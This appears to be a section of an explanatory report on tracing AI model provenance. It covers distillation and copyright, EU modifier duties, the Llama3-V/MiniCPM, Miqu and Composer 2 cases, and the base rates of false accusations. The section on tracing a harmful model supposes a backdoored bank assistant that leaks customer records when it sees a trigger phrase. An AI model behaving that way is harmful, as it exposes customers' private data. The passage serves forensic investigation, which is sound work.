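Copyright seems an even weaker tool against distillation. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) argues that copyright protects only human authorship, so a model's outputs have no copyright for the developer of a student model to infringe. He cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which an American court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. He adds that distillation copies behaviour, and that copyright doesn't cover ideas, systems or methods of operation.

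Karim limits this conclusion to traditional copyright doctrine. The conclusion also doesn't cover outputs that reproduce passages a person wrote, and it doesn't affect contracts. For a company like Anthropic, which says Chinese developers distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts, the more promising claims concern its terms of service and the accounts. Anthropic would need to show who controlled the accounts and which terms they had accepted, and a watermark found in the student model would not show either.

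### Duties of modifiers in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's rough test, set out in guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For example, it has to document its changes, including any new training data.

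If the original model took 900 units of computing power to train, a fine-tuning run of 10 units would be far below the threshold, and a continued pretraining run of 400 units would exceed it. Comparing weights helps a regulator only with the first step, finding an undisclosed base model. It can't measure the computing power used since, because how far the weights move depends only loosely on the amount of further training.

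### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024 Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Four days later a GitHub user pointed out that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had released the MiniCPM model earlier in May.

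A matching configuration is weak evidence, but the Chinese team had stronger evidence from unpublished data. It had scanned and labelled ancient Chinese characters from a collection called the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the team, said Llama3-V could also read the characters and made the same mistakes as the team's model. Only the Chinese team had the data, so an independent developer couldn't have trained on those labels, and the test also settled which model was built from the other. The characters worked much like a trigger, although nobody had planted them for that purpose.

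There was evidence from the weights as well. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. If the weights themselves had a standard deviation of 0.02, the cosine between the models would be about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(0.0014/0.02)^2}}\approx 0.998.$$

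BestHub suggests that someone may have added random noise to the MiniCPM weights. That is possible, but light fine-tuning can also leave small differences centred on zero.

The cosine alone would have been misleading because ModelBest had built MiniCPM's language component on Llama 3 8B, so another developer who started from Llama 3 would also have ended up with similar weights. A better test subtracts Llama 3's weights from those of both models and compares the differences. If MiniCPM's training had changed a typical weight by 0.003, and a copy had unrelated noise of 0.0014 added, the cosine between the two sets of differences would still be about 0.91. The changes made by a separate team training on different data should have little in common with MiniCPM's.

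TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Sharma and Garg apologised and said they would withdraw the model. According to Zhu and Zhao (2024), the two said that Aljadery had written the code and that their own role was to promote the project, and they regretted not having done "the full diligence to verify" its novelty. Nothing in the model's weights could confirm or refute this account of who did what.

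### The Miqu leak

In early 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a strong language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users guessed it came from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he describes the file as a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

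Zhu and colleagues' test later linked Miqu to Llama 2 with an extremely small p-value. The result is correct, but someone with only the p-value would have thought of Meta rather than Mistral and learned nothing about the leak. Comparing the file with Mistral's own weights, or finding Mistral's watermark in it, could connect it to Mistral. A different watermark in each customer's copy could also identify the customer, but finding the employee would still take access records or a confession.

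Miqu was a leak of private weights, which made it a better candidate for a trade-secret or contract claim than most disputes over open models. Mensch's visible response was much milder. His Hugging Face activity page shows that he opened a discussion on Miqu's page titled *Might consider attribution*, where one commenter remarked that Mistral had let the model stay online.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

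In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outsiders couldn't compare the two models' weights because Cursor kept Composer's private. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn routed the tool's traffic through his own computer and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

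An identifier alone doesn't prove which model is running, because an engineer could have left an old one in place after changing the model. Cursor's admission within hours settled the matter. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. On that figure, Cursor's own training would have used about three times as much computing power as the base, far above the European Commission's one-third threshold. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning.

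Whether Cursor broke a licence is less clear. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence with one extra condition, which Hugging Face displays with the model. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently show the name "Kimi K2" in its interface. A user's comment under *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the same condition for K2.5. VentureBeat suggests Cursor may not have met it at first. But Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. To prove a breach, an accuser would need to know Cursor's revenue and the terms of that partnership, since a separate commercial licence can replace the public one.

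Moonshot publicly welcomed Cursor's use of its model, Kimi, and Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi from the start. Customers still had reason to care about the omission, because some organisations restrict which suppliers they use, whatever the licence allows. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor started from Kimi's open weights again for the next version, Composer 2.5.

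### Tracing a harmful model

An investigator who finds a model that writes malware or leaks data usually wants to know what else is at risk. Cisco lists answering that question among the uses of its toolkit, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco Releases Open Source Tool for AI Model Provenance*.

Suppose a bank's assistant reveals customer records whenever a message contains a certain phrase. By comparing weights, the bank traces the assistant to a public base model through two intermediate fine-tuned versions. If the base model reacts to the phrase the same way, the bank should check every other product built on it and warn its developer. If only the second version and the assistant react, the fault probably entered during the second round of fine-tuning, and products built directly on the first version are less of a concern. A model that doesn't react may still have the fault, because later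 training can make a hidden behaviour easier or harder to trigger.

A comparison can also narrow down when weights were stolen. If a leaked file is identical to a checkpoint that the developer saved on 3 March, the thief must have copied it on or after that day, and the developer can look up who opened that checkpoint. If the file matches a version that only one customer received, the developer can start the search with that customer.

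A model's weights don't record who changed them. Anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it and upload the result under a false name, so a match identifies the base model but leaves many possible culprits. If two harmful models changed from the same base in nearly the same direction, one person may have made both, or two strangers could have used the same malicious examples. Gueta and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same data also produces such similarities. To identify the person responsible, an investigator needs upload accounts, payment records, server logs or seized computers.

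A match also doesn't make the developer of the base model responsible for misuse. Some developers forbid harmful uses in their licences, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that such terms don't physically prevent misuse once people can download the weights. Standard open-source licences can't restrict what people use a work for, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that Alibaba mostly releases Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention its usage policy in their model cards. Someone who adapted such a model to write malware might well commit a crime without breaching the licence.

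### How many accusations would be false

How much a match means depends partly on how the investigator found the suspect model. Suppose a developer scans a site for descendants of its model, using a test with a 1% false positive rate. If the site hosts 10,000 independent models, the test will flag about 100 of them. If the site also hosts 20 descendants and the test finds 95% of them, that adds 19 correct matches. Only 19 of the roughly 119 flagged models, or 16%, are descendants, even though the test is right about 99% of the time.

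In general, if a fraction $r$ of the models are descendants, the test finds a fraction $t$ of those, and its false positive rate is $f$, then

$$P(\text{descendant}\mid\text{match})=\frac{rt}{rt+(1-r)f}.$$

Now suppose the developer tests a single model because a former employee of the rival has reported copying, and that this report alone puts the probability of copying at $r=0.5$. A match on the same test raises that probability to 99%. A developer who scanned 10,000 models and then presented one match as if that model had been the only suspect would mislead the public about how likely copying is.

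With a threshold strict enough to cut the false positive rate to 0.01%, the scan would flag about one independent model. If it still found 19 descendants, about 95% of its matches would be correct. But confirming such a low rate by experiment would take about 30,000 independent pairs without an error. In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec and several other methods on 55 pairs, some of them related. Even 55 unrelated pairs without an error would not rule out a false positive rate of 5%. Two of the other methods also gave unrelated models high similarity scores with Llama 2 7B. One scored OPT-6.7B at 1.0000, and another scored Qwen2.5 7B at 0.997.

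Zhu and colleagues' matching test can keep false matches rare even when a developer scans many models, because its error rate comes from a symmetry argument and the developer can set the threshold as low as necessary. With a threshold of one in a million, about 1% of scans of 10,000 models would produce a false match. However, someone who copies a model and reorders its hidden units will evade the test.

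A developer could also run a second test on the 119 flagged models. If its errors were independent of the first test's, a 1% false positive rate would leave about one of the 100 innocent models flagged. Two tests of behaviour won't give that protection, because an innocent model trained on similar text can falsely match on both. It is better to compare weights after a test of behaviour, and to ask the developers of flagged models for their training records before accusing anyone in public.
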